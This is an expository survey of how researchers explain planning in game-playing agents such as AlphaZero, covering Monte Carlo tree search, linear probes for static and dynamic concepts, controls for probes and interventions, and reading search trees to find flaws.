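# Explaining planning and tree search in game-playing agents through dynamic concepts

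## Search, neural networks and concepts in game-playing agents

Most strong game-playing programs pair a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible continuations, though some recent ones play well with the network alone. Explaining a program's move means describing, in terms a person can follow, which future positions the move is meant to lead to and why the program rejected the alternatives. Since 2023, researchers have looked for part of this explanation in *dynamic concepts* (some papers write "dynamical"), which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that track a sequence of future positions as well as the current one. They have mainly studied chess, because its players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position.

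Researchers in this area usually study AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-game chess match in which AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion program of the older, hand-tuned kind. Researchers outside DeepMind often use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero.

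### The policy and value network

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns two outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each possible move, as a first guess at what to play. The *value* estimates the expected result on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. In chess, the input is a stack of 8×8 grids that mark where each type of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it, with a few more grids for information such as castling rights. The policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

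Both outputs learn from self-play. After each game the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's predicted value, π is the list of move probabilities from the search, and p is the network's own policy. The last term only keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term matters most for what follows, since it pulls the policy towards the search's move probabilities. Each search during training ran 800 simulations, so the network learns to predict in one pass the move probabilities that such a search would produce.

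### Monte Carlo tree search

The search itself is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a *search tree*, a branching record of the positions examined so far, with the present position at the root and statistics attached to every move. A simulation is one trip down this tree and back. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into four phases:

1. **Selection.** From the root, the program picks a move, then a reply, and so on, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
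2. **Expansion.** It adds that position, and the network's policy supplies a starting probability for every legal move there.
3. **Evaluation.** The network's value output estimates the result from the new position, so there is no need to play the game out.
4. **Backup.** The program carries the estimate back up the path to the root. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its average value shifts to take in the new estimate, with the sign reversed wherever the other side is to move.

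Other accounts divide the same procedure into a different number of phases. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), for example, has three because it treats evaluation as part of expansion. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the network's policy output controls how broad the tree becomes, while its value output controls how deep the tree has to go.

Everything turns on how the program selects a move in the first phase. It gives each candidate a score and follows the highest. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, writes the rule for Leela Chess Zero as

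U = Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value over the simulations that have gone through it. P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times it has been visited, and ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is large for a move with a high policy probability and few visits, and shrinks as the move is visited more. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) describes the rule as balancing the exploitation of moves with high estimated value against the exploration of rarely visited moves that the policy favours.

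Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 16 visits from a position with three candidate moves, so that √(ΣN) = 4.

| Move | Q | P | N | Second term | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.5 × 4 / 12 = 0.167 | 0.467 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 × 4 / 4 = 0.300 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 × 4 / 3 = 0.267 | 0.317 |

The next simulation goes through B, although A has the best average and by far the most visits. If the new position's value is −0.20 for the side choosing the move, B's average falls to 0.10 and its score to about 0.35, and the search returns to A. If the value is 0.60, B's average rises to 0.30, its score becomes about 0.55, and the search stays with B.

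In some agents, c varies. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) gives a version in which c grows with the logarithm of the total visits, so longer searches put slightly more weight on exploration.

When the simulations run out, the program chooses a move by visit count rather than by score. In training, AlphaZero picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits at the root; in match play, it picks the most visited move. If the search in the table stopped after 16 visits, the match-play program would play A, even though the search would have visited B next. A *line* is a path of successive moves through the tree. The chosen line is the one the search ranks highest, and a rejected line is one it explored but ranked lower, by value or by visit count.

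A conventional chess engine assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of a single final position up to the root, whereas AlphaZero averages over all the positions it has evaluated below a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because the network's errors tend to cancel. It also means that no single future position accounts for the value at the root, which matters for any attempt to explain the search.

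### Two places where planning may happen

The search tree is the obvious place to look for an agent's plans. It is an ordinary data structure, so anyone who runs the program can print its positions and the values of Q, P and N for every move. But the network may also compute information about future moves. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of computation between its input and its two outputs, and anything they compute about future moves is not stored as a list of positions.

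The training loss gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because a network that could compute some consequences of a move inside its own layers would match the search's recommendations better than one that could not. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) found a sign of something similar in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game without being given the rules. On Atari video games, they cut the search to a single simulation, which amounts to acting on the policy alone, and MuZero still played well. They took this to suggest that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

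That phrase could mean two things. The network might carry out something like a small search as it runs, or it might have stored, over a million training steps, which moves the search usually recommends in a given type of situation. We would expect good play without search in either case, so playing strength cannot distinguish between them. The policy also did not learn everything the search could provide, since extra search improved MuZero's play much more in Go than in the Atari games.

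The tree also depends on the network. Every position in the tree gets its value from a pass through the network, so any look-ahead inside the network affects the value of every node. In MuZero, the nodes are hidden states rather than board positions. Each hidden state is a list of numbers that the network computes from the previous hidden state and a hypothetical move. Nothing in the training requires these states to correspond to a real board, so a person could print the whole tree and still be unable to read it.

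### Activations, concept vectors, probes and interventions

Researchers who study the inside of a network start with its *activations*, the numbers that an intermediate layer computes for a given input. Each block in AlphaZero outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations per position. Few of these have a recognisable meaning on their own, so researchers look for combinations. A *concept vector* assigns a weight to each activation, which defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The dot product, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the concept is present.

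For example, a layer with only two activations might have the concept vector (0.8, −0.5) for "the king is in danger". A position with activations (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9, and a position with activations (1, 2) scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.2. By this measure, the king is in danger in the first position but not in the second.

A *linear probe* finds such weights from examples. The researcher labels many positions according to whether the concept holds, records the activations for each, and fits the weights (and a constant) that best predict the labels. The probe is then tested on positions it has not seen. It has to be simple, because a powerful probe could compute the concept from the location of the pieces, and its success would then reveal nothing about the network. Using a linear probe, however, assumes that networks encode concepts as directions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues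 (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call this a strong assumption. They defend it by pointing to its success across many kinds of network, but concede that methods that rely on it may miss concepts with a more complex encoding.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the network uses it requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes the activations and checks how the network's output changes. In the example, adding twice the concept vector to the second position's activations turns (1, 2) into (2.6, 1), and the score rises from −0.2 to 1.58. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on the altered activations. If the network now puts more probability on moves that defend the king, the direction probably plays a part in the choice of move. If nothing changes,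 the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use to choose moves. A related technique, *activation patching*, replaces some of the activations with those from a run on a different position.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Before the work on plans, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) brought probing to AlphaZero in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They asked whether a program that had never seen a human game had still learned the concepts human players use. They treated a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. They used the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, and wrote 116 more concepts themselves. The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human chess.

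They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, on versions of the network saved over a million training steps. Their what–when–where plots show how well a probe can predict a given concept at each depth and each stage of training. Every plot includes two controls, a probe on the raw input and a probe on the untrained network, and a concept counts as learned only where its probe on the trained network beats both. The second control matters because probes can detect some concepts without any training of the network. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) applied the same method to agents on small boards, and their probes could detect material advantage in the untrained network on the 6×6 board.

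In AlphaZero, many concepts were hard to predict until around 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose steeply over the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. In an earlier, longer preprint with the same title (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer on and from 64,000 steps on. It predicted other concepts less well, particularly those about pawns, and some became less predictable in the later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that in such cases the network may use the information and then discard it, or may keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

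There were also hints that the network looks ahead. The probe for whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move became more accurate all the way through the network. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe for Stockfish's total score rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this is because AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so its network has to allow for the coming recapture, whereas Stockfish extends its search until the exchange is over. The preprint concluded that the network had at least a one-move look-ahead. The published article says more cautiously that it "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. This caution seems right, since a network could recognise a mate threat from the arrangement of pieces around the king without computing the mating move.

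The preprint acknowledges that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. The usual remedy is intervention, but this is difficult in chess because changing one concept can change others. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that it never reaches in play, and the later layers may then produce incoherent output.

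More recently, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) probed a different type of chess network, a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The study tested for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre, using 1,500 expert-labelled positions. In the early layers, its best method, a sparse concept vector, distinguished positions with a concept from those without it 77% to 86% of the time, where chance is 50%. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%.

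Lomasov and colleagues also tried the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. Accuracy fell again. The abstract puts the loss at 10–20%, but the figures for individual concepts show losses of 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers move towards "alien" representations. The evidence does not establish this, because a probe's accuracy would also fall if the later layers kept the concept in a non-linear form, as McGrath and colleagues pointed out, and a probe fitted to ordinary chess may work poorly on Chess960 regardless of what the network has learned. In AlphaZero, by contrast, probe accuracy for many concepts stayed level through the later layers and fell only for some, such as Stockfish's scores for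 threats and material.

### Static and dynamic concepts

Each concept discussed so far describes a single position. McGrath and colleagues deliberately left out the search and studied only the network, to capture what their preprint calls the "intuitive" side of chess. This is a serious limitation for explaining plans. Suppose a knight steps back to the edge of the board so that it can reach a strong central square two moves later. A probe for mobility, applied to the position right after the retreat, would show a loss of mobility. The move is good because of the positions that follow, and because the other lines lead to nothing as good. A function that takes one position and returns one number cannot represent either reason.

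Poupart makes the same complaint about methods that work from a single hidden state, and it was the starting point for Schut and colleagues, who wanted concepts that give rise to a plan. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, uses a driving example to distinguish static from dynamic concepts. A car being on the highway is a *static concept*, which one photograph can show, while the car accelerating is a *dynamic concept*, because acceleration is a change in speed over time and can't be seen in a single photograph of the car on the road.

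AlphaZero's input includes the seven preceding positions, so a single input already contains some movement, but only past movement. The positions that make up a plan have not occurred yet and have to be found in the search tree. A dynamic concept can still be one vector in the space of activations, like a static concept, but its dot product with the activations has to behave in a certain way along a whole line of play. For instance, it may have to be higher at each step of the line that the search chose than at the same step of a line that it rejected.

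## What counts as planning, and what evidence would show it

A direction in a network's activations may track a line of play because the network is carrying out a plan, or for some simpler reason. To tell these apart, we need a definition of planning that works when there is no search tree to inspect, and we need to know how an agent that does not plan would perform on the same tests.

### Planning with and without a world model

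*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* defines planning as using a world model to construct imagined future trajectories. A world model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its world model, and MuZero learns its own. This is the usual definition of planning, and it works well for programs with a search because anyone can check whether they plan by reading the code.

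This definition also covers planning that happens only during training. In *decision-time planning*, the agent uses the model to choose its next action. In *background planning*, it uses the model to improve its policy, which can then act without the model. A chess network that learned from search and now plays without it is the product of a great deal of background planning, but it is much less clear whether the network plans when it chooses a move.

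If planning requires an explicit world model, the answer is simply no, because the network has no such component. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to ask the question of exactly this kind of agent. They studied a *model-free* agent, meaning one without an explicit world model, that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

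1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence how it acts.

The agent may predict the consequences by any method, so experiments can test whether a model-free agent plans, which the older definition ruled out in advance. But "predicting consequences" could cover almost anything. AlphaZero's value output predicts the result of the game from a single position, so in a loose sense every network with a value output predicts consequences, and nearly every trained game-playing agent would count as evaluating plans. The condition is useful only if it requires the prediction to concern a particular sequence of actions and to change when that sequence would lead somewhere else.

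The choice of definition also affects what we can claim when we explain a move. If the agent evaluated a line and moved accordingly, the line is part of the reason for the move. If it did not, a person may still find a good line that begins with that move, but the line is a justification the person has supplied. In practice, an agent that works out consequences should also cope when its usual response fails, unlike an agent with only stored responses.

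Bush and colleagues look for a different kind of evidence for each condition. They use probes to find concepts that represent future actions or their effects. They then examine how the decoded plans develop, including whether the agent drops or improves bad ones. Finally, they intervene on the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. They call their evidence on how the agent forms and evaluates plans qualitative. Evaluation is probably the hardest of the three conditions to establish, because a plan might improve for reasons unrelated to any prediction of its outcome.

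### Three hard cases

If a robot moves through a fixed maze by always keeping its right hand on the wall, its current square and heading determine where it will be ten steps later. Its network could have one unit for each combination of square and heading, active only when the robot is in that state. A linear probe could then predict the robot's position ten steps ahead with perfect accuracy by connecting each unit to the square the robot will reach from there. The probe would have learned the robot's route, but the network would represent only the robot's current square and heading.

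This robot neither forms nor evaluates plans, yet it could pass an intervention test as well as the probing test. If a researcher switches off the active unit and switches on another, the robot will turn as it would have turned in the other place, and the "future path" that the probe decodes will change to match. A network can therefore pass both tests without having a plan. A better test changes the consequences of the route. Suppose the network also receives a map, and the researcher blocks a corridor several turns ahead. A planner would take a different turn now, whereas the wall-follower would continue until it reached the obstruction.

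A memorised opening is a less clear case of planning. A chess program that plays from a stored list of opening moves has a sequence of future actions, and that sequence determines what it plays. But the program doesn't evaluate the moves when it plays them, because someone else judged the line to be good long before the game. We can test for this by changing a detail that spoils the line, such as moving one pawn so that the usual sacrifice loses a piece for nothing. A program that predicts consequences will then deviate from the line, unlike one that only recites it.

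In a neural network, the boundary is blurred. A network might store thousands of short fragments, such as a typical three-move attack on a castled king, and combine them to suit the position. If it also checks whether the combination works in that position, it seems reasonable to call the result planning, even though most of it came from memory. The three conditions do not specify how much checking is enough.

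The last case is a network that examines only one future line. Suppose it computes that if it sacrifices its queen, the king must capture and a rook then gives checkmate, and it plays the sacrifice. The network evaluated this line if it would have played a different move had the mate not worked. If it would have sacrificed the queen anyway, it may represent the mate but does not use it to decide. A researcher cannot tell which is true from one position, and needs pairs of nearly identical positions where the mate works in one and fails in the other.

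Even a network that passes this test has not compared several candidates, so it is useful to have a weaker word than *planning* for what it does. *Look-ahead* means using information about possible future moves to choose the present one. *Planning* also requires the agent to form candidate sequences, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on the result. Bush and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that earlier work on a chess network found evidence of look-ahead but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

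### Evidence from behaviour

The simplest evidence comes from the agent's behavior. A planner should benefit from extra time, because it can examine more possibilities or explore the same ones further. Consistent with this, the Sokoban agent solves some additional puzzles when researchers make it stand still for the first five steps while its network keeps running.

Improvement with extra time doesn't show that an agent is planning, because many other computations also improve with more time. In a network where each pass carries information only between neighbouring squares, extra passes let information arrive from the far side of the board, which would help an agent that follows fixed rules as well as one that plans. Bush and colleagues accept that mechanisms other than planning could produce this improvement, and give that as their reason for looking inside the network. A lack of improvement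 wouldn't be informative either, because an agent's network may be unable to use the extra time. AlphaZero's network performs a fixed number of steps for each position, so it can't use extra time unless a search calls it repeatedly.

When an agent has a search, researchers can vary it directly. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) did this for MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. The researchers trained versions that used the search for some purposes but not others. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

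| Use of the search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead, for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search to choose moves during training, one step for targets | 66.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for both purposes during training, none when tested | 90.3% |
| Full search during training and when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. In a separate comparison, removing search from fully trained agents lowered their performance by only 7.4 percentage points. Policies trained with search trees only two moves deep still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees helped in both.

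These results weaken the common argument that an agent must be planning because it is good at a game that requires planning. Of the eight tasks, only Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, gained much from search at test time. Sokoban did not, even though it has a reputation for requiring planning because a single careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

However, the small gain from search at test time does not show whether the policy relies on stored responses or does some of the search's work internally. MuZero's good play with a single simulation left the same question open. Worse play with more search also does not show that planning is useless. When the researchers replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, trying every first move once and picking the one with the highest value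 was much worse than following the policy. The researchers suggest that the value estimates were unreliable for moves the policy rarely plays, so the problem in this case was the evaluation.

More recently, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used both behaviour and probing to make a positive case for planning in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They built ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96×96 squares where an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it. It has no world model, but its recurrent network carries 512 numbers from one step to the next, which gives it a memory.

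The trained agents first explored in widening loops and later returned to good feeding places by direct routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions about which place to revisit. The agents preferred places they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows (their food), and tended to avoid places where they had met predators. An agent without the recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Linear decoders trained on the 512 numbers predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50–100 steps ahead.

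They interpret this as evidence of a capacity for planning. But an agent could behave this way by scoring each remembered place on what happened there before and walking towards the best one. Such an agent would need memory and a sense of direction, but it would not need to represent a sequence of actions or predict its outcome.

The decoding result is also weaker evidence of planning than it sounds. The decoders could recover past positions over about the same range as future ones. We would expect this if they mainly read the agent's present position, because an agent is usually not far from where it was 50 steps ago or where it will be 50 steps from now. Decoding of position relative to the agent, which is closer to what a route would specify, was at chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had also trained these agents to report their own position as an additional task. Without that task,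 decoding fell to chance, while the agents' movement patterns changed little, although they performed worse in large arenas. So the planned-looking routes did not seem to depend on the information the decoders found. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they did not test whether any internal plan influenced the agents' behavior.

### What a probe has to beat

A probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. Probing for plans requires the same two controls that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero, a probe on the raw input and a probe on an untrained network. For the wall-following robot, the usefulness of the raw-input control depends on the form of the input. If the input already has a separate number for each square and heading, a probe on it will also be perfect, which shows that perfect accuracy on the network is not evidence of a plan. If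 the input is a camera image, the probe on it will probably fail, and the network will appear to contain a plan when it has only computed where the robot is.

The comparison also depends on how much of the input the baseline receives. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if it did so at all. Their baseline scored about 0.23 when it received only the square in question and about 0.46 when it received the surrounding 3×3 squares, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network's activations at one square can contain information from distant parts of the board. Beating a single-square baseline therefore shows that the network has gathered and processed information, which is necessary for planning but far from sufficient.

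A *control task* addresses a different worry, that the probe learns to predict the labels itself instead of detecting a concept the network represents. Hewitt and Liang developed the procedure for language models, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, by Lovering, Forde and colleagues, adapted it to study AlphaZero in the board game Hex. Lovering and colleagues moved the cells to random new places, using the same rearrangement for every board. The scrambled boards keep all the original information and their original labels, but the shapes no longer mean anything in Hex. They then trained new probes on the network's activations for these boards. A probe's *selectivity* is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled boards. If a probe gets 95% on real boards and 90% on scrambled ones, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and most of its success has nothing to do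 with the network's grasp of Hex. Lovering and colleagues found that probes easily detected two patterns called ladders but had low selectivity, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges of the board and have few possible arrangements.

Accuracy can also be a misleading score for a probe. Plans usually involve a small part of the board, so most squares have the label "never", meaning that the agent will not step there again. If the labels are up, down, left, right and never, and 90% of squares are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate without identifying any of the agent's planned moves.

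The *macro F1* score corrects for this. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's answers with that label that are right, and recall is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "never", the lazy probe has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.8 / 1.9 = 0.947. For each of the four directions, its recall is 0, so its F1 is also 0. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, 0.947 / 5, or about 0.19. The baseline given a single square scored similarly, with an F1 of 0.90 for "never", 0.23 for "right" and 0 for the other three directions.

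Macro F1 scores each square separately, whereas a plan is a connected sequence. If a probe reads each square of a ten-square path correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read the whole path correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Errors on neighbouring squares may well be correlated, so the real figure could be higher. Researchers who claim that the network represents a complete plan should therefore also check how often the decoded path is unbroken.

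### Represented but not used

A probe can pass all of these controls and still find information that plays no part in the agent's decisions. A network has to keep far more information than it needs for any one move. Some of it may be left over from earlier steps of the computation, or may be correlated with information the network does use.

The Hex study compared probes directly with behaviour. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. A basic pattern is the bridge, two pieces that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player takes the other and completes the connection. Lovering and colleagues tested nine such patterns on a 9×9 board, with probes at every layer and at 21 stages of training.

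For each pattern, they also built 100 boards where the agent's moves would show whether it could use the pattern. In the bridge test, the opponent plays into one of the two shared cells, and the agent loses the game unless it replies in the other. Two other patterns concern moves to avoid. A *dead cell* cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, and a *captured cell* is one that a player can make dead. Filling either wastes a move, so the agent passes the test if it leaves such cells alone as the game continues.

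By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win, but in the tests with dead and captured cells it still made pointless moves 25% of the time. The probes could detect dead and captured cells to some extent, but with lower selectivity than the helpful patterns, so part of the explanation may be that the network represented them less well. Lovering and colleagues also point out that a wasted move isn't penalized if it doesn't change who wins. Training rewards only the result, so it does little to teach the agent to avoid these moves, even where the network represents the patterns.

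The study also found a gap in the other direction, with the agent's performance on the behavioural tests beginning to improve before the probes' performance did. The full agent, with search, passed more tests earlier than the policy network alone. Search apparently let the agent use the patterns before the network learned to represent them by being trained to match the search. So when an agent with search passes a behavioural test, that does not show that its network represents the concept.

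Lovering and colleagues note two limits. First, they did not test whether an error in recognising a pattern leads to an error in play on the same board, so they show only a correlation between representation and use. Second, in all their tests of helpful patterns, the right move blocks a chain that is about to win the game for the opponent. An agent that had learned only to block such chains could do well without distinguishing the patterns, although the tested agent's results did differ somewhat between patterns.

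Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, measured how closely probe accuracy reflects a concept's importance. He used Stockfish, which evaluates positions with a small neural network. For each concept, such as having a queen when the opponent has none, he trained one version of the network with the relevant positions in its training data and one without, then had the two play each other. He measured the concept's importance by how much playing strength was lost without those positions, in Elo points (the scale of chess ratings).

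Probe accuracy and importance were only moderately correlated, at 0.68 to 0.73 depending on the type of probe, so differences in accuracy account for about half of the variation in importance. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not help. The correlations were then 0.64 to 0.72, understandably, because that control shows whether training put the information there, not whether the agent needs it. Subtracting the accuracy on the version trained without the concept instead raised the correlations to between 0.83 and 0.92.

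These figures are rough because Pálsson plotted only six concepts. Removing positions from the training data may also remove other useful lessons, so the loss in Elo does not isolate the effect of one concept. The general finding still matters for work on plans: a high probe score is some evidence that the agent uses a concept, but researchers cannot use probe accuracy to rank concepts by how much the agent relies on each one.

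A low score is also inconclusive, because the simple probes that researchers usually prefer can miss information that is present. In another experiment, Pálsson trained a network to compress chess positions and then reconstruct them. If the network can reconstruct whether White has a queen, that information must have passed through the compressed layer. Linear probes on that layer did not detect the network's growing ability to transmit this information, but a probe that was itself a small neural network did.

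### Controls for interventions

Interventions test more directly whether an agent uses a concept. But almost any large enough change to a network's activations will alter its play. If adding a "defend the king" vector makes the agent play a different move, this might show only that the vector disturbed the network.

A standard control is to add random vectors of about the same length. Bush and colleagues did this when trying to make the agent take the longer of two routes through a puzzle. Random vectors produced the longer route in 4% to 34% of cases, depending on the layer and the type of puzzle. In most of their tests, a 30% success rate for the concept vector would therefore not have been evidence that it had a specific effect, though it might have seemed so without the control.

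It also helps to predict a specific effect in advance, because the more detailed the prediction, the less likely it is that disruption alone would fulfil it. Predicting that the agent will play differently is weak, and predicting that it will play worse is hardly stronger, since damage usually makes play worse. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the particular longer route they had chosen. An agent that wandered about in confusion would count as a failure, and so would one that took the longer route but could not finish.

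A prediction that tests for planning should also distinguish a plan from a simpler cause. If adding a vector for "move left" makes the agent move left, the vector affects the next action. If the vector represents a step several moves ahead, a change in the moves leading up to that step is stronger evidence of planning. The wall-following robot would be unlikely to pass this test if a researcher changed the decoded destination but not the robot's representation of its present square. In fact, the researcher couldn't change the destination alone, because the robot's network has no separate representation of it.

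Some researchers instead remove a concept from the activations. Pálsson's review of this work gives two reasons for caution. Removal can destroy other features the network needs, because the probe that identified the concept may have relied partly on them, so a drop in performance may be a side effect. Later layers can also recover some of what was removed, so the lack of an effect doesn't prove that the network didn't use the concept.

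The remaining risk is that the intervention pushes the activations outside their normal range, a problem that McGrath and colleagues raised for chess. Suppose that in ordinary games the dot product with a concept vector lies between −3 and 4, and an intervention raises it to 20. The later layers never received such a value in training, so we can learn little from their output about how the agent normally chooses a move.

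Random vectors of equal length do not fully control for this. In a layer with two activations, for example, the first might typically vary by 5 from one position to another and the second by only 0.5. Shifting the first by 3 keeps it well within the range the network encounters in play, but shifting the second by 3 is six times its usual variation. If the concept vector points along the first and a random vector of length 3 points along the second, the random vector disturbs the network much more, even though the concept vector has the same length. The random vector might then fail to produce the predicted behaviour only because it disrupts the network's computation.

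As a precaution, researchers can repeat the intervention at several strengths and see whether the effect already appears while the activations are still in their usual range. They can also use the vector for a different concept as the control, since it is more likely than a random one to point in a direction along which the activations normally vary. A third check is whether the agent still plays sensibly in situations that the concept should not affect. Activation patching also reduces the risk, because every number it inserts comes from a real run of the network, but the combination of numbers may still be new. For example, if the activations for one part of the board come from a position where the king is under attack, and the rest from one where it is safe, the network may be in a state that no real position would produce.

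## Explaining a decision from the search tree itself

When an agent runs an explicit search, the search tree contains part of the explanation for its move. A person can often use the visits, values and policy probabilities recorded there to work out why the agent chose one move over another, without looking inside the network.

### Reading a small tree

Suppose White has three candidate moves, and a Monte Carlo tree search has run 100 simulations. All values are from White's side.

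| White's move | Policy probability | Visits | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to the open file | 0.4 | 78 | 0.23 |
| Queen takes pawn | 0.5 | 14 | −0.09 |
| Pawn advance | 0.1 | 8 | 0.16 |

The agent plays the rook move, which has the most visits. To find the preferred line, we start from this move and follow the most visited move at each step. If the visits along the line are 78, 55, 31, 12 and 3, only three simulations reached the fifth move, so the agent may well play something else if the game gets that far.

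The queen capture looked good at first. The policy gave it the highest probability, and the network valued the position right after it at 0.40. The other 13 simulations continued to one of Black's replies:

| Black's reply | Visits | Average value for White |
|---|---|---|
| Castling | 3 | 0.40 |
| Bishop retreat | 2 | 0.35 |
| Knight attacks the queen | 8 | −0.45 |

The knight move refutes the capture because the queen has no safe square. But the capture's average value also includes simulations in which Black played weaker replies: (0.40 + 3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.35 − 8 × 0.45) / 14 = −0.09. Someone who saw only the first table would think the capture is slightly bad, but it loses the queen. A good explanation should therefore include the refuting reply and its value.

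Nothing refutes the pawn advance. Its value is close to that of the rook move, and it received few visits largely because the policy gave it a low probability. The agent passed over the pawn advance because the search hardly explored it. A program that explains the tree could run more simulations from that move before giving a reason.

### Looking for flaws in an agent's trees

Real trees are much larger, and people may not be able to find anything useful in them. Lam, Lin and colleagues tested whether they can in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), with an agent for Tug of War, a strategy game they built on the StarCraft 2 engine. Each player has one base in each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march down the lane and attack. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins.

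The agent looks two purchases ahead, which is one minute of play. It uses a fixed-depth search that assumes best play by both sides, rather than MCTS. At the first step it considers 20 of its own actions and 10 of its opponent's, and at the second step 5 and 3, so a tree can end in 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 futures. One neural network predicts the next state and another estimates the chance of winning. Each state is a list of readable quantities, such as the health of the bases and the number of soldiers in each part of a lane, so a person can check every prediction against the rules.

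The participants were five people who had built the system, three software developers and two designers of the agent. They worked together for about four hours on 13 games the agent had lost. The interface first showed them the preferred line, and they could then open others. Early decisions were uninformative because nearly all actions had similar estimates. The group therefore concentrated on moments just before the estimated chance of winning fell sharply, and on decisions where the estimates differed a lot between actions.

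They found several kinds of flaw. In one tree, a badly damaged base regained health, which the rules do not allow. In another, the opponent had two soldiers but no building that could produce soldiers of that type. Two nearly identical futures had opposite predictions about which enemy base would fall. In one line, the agent's own base was destroyed, but the search continued past the end of the game and gave the agent some chance of winning, so it ranked a losing line too high. The group then wrote a script to look for bases that regained health. It found this error in four of six lost games, at the decision just before the loss.

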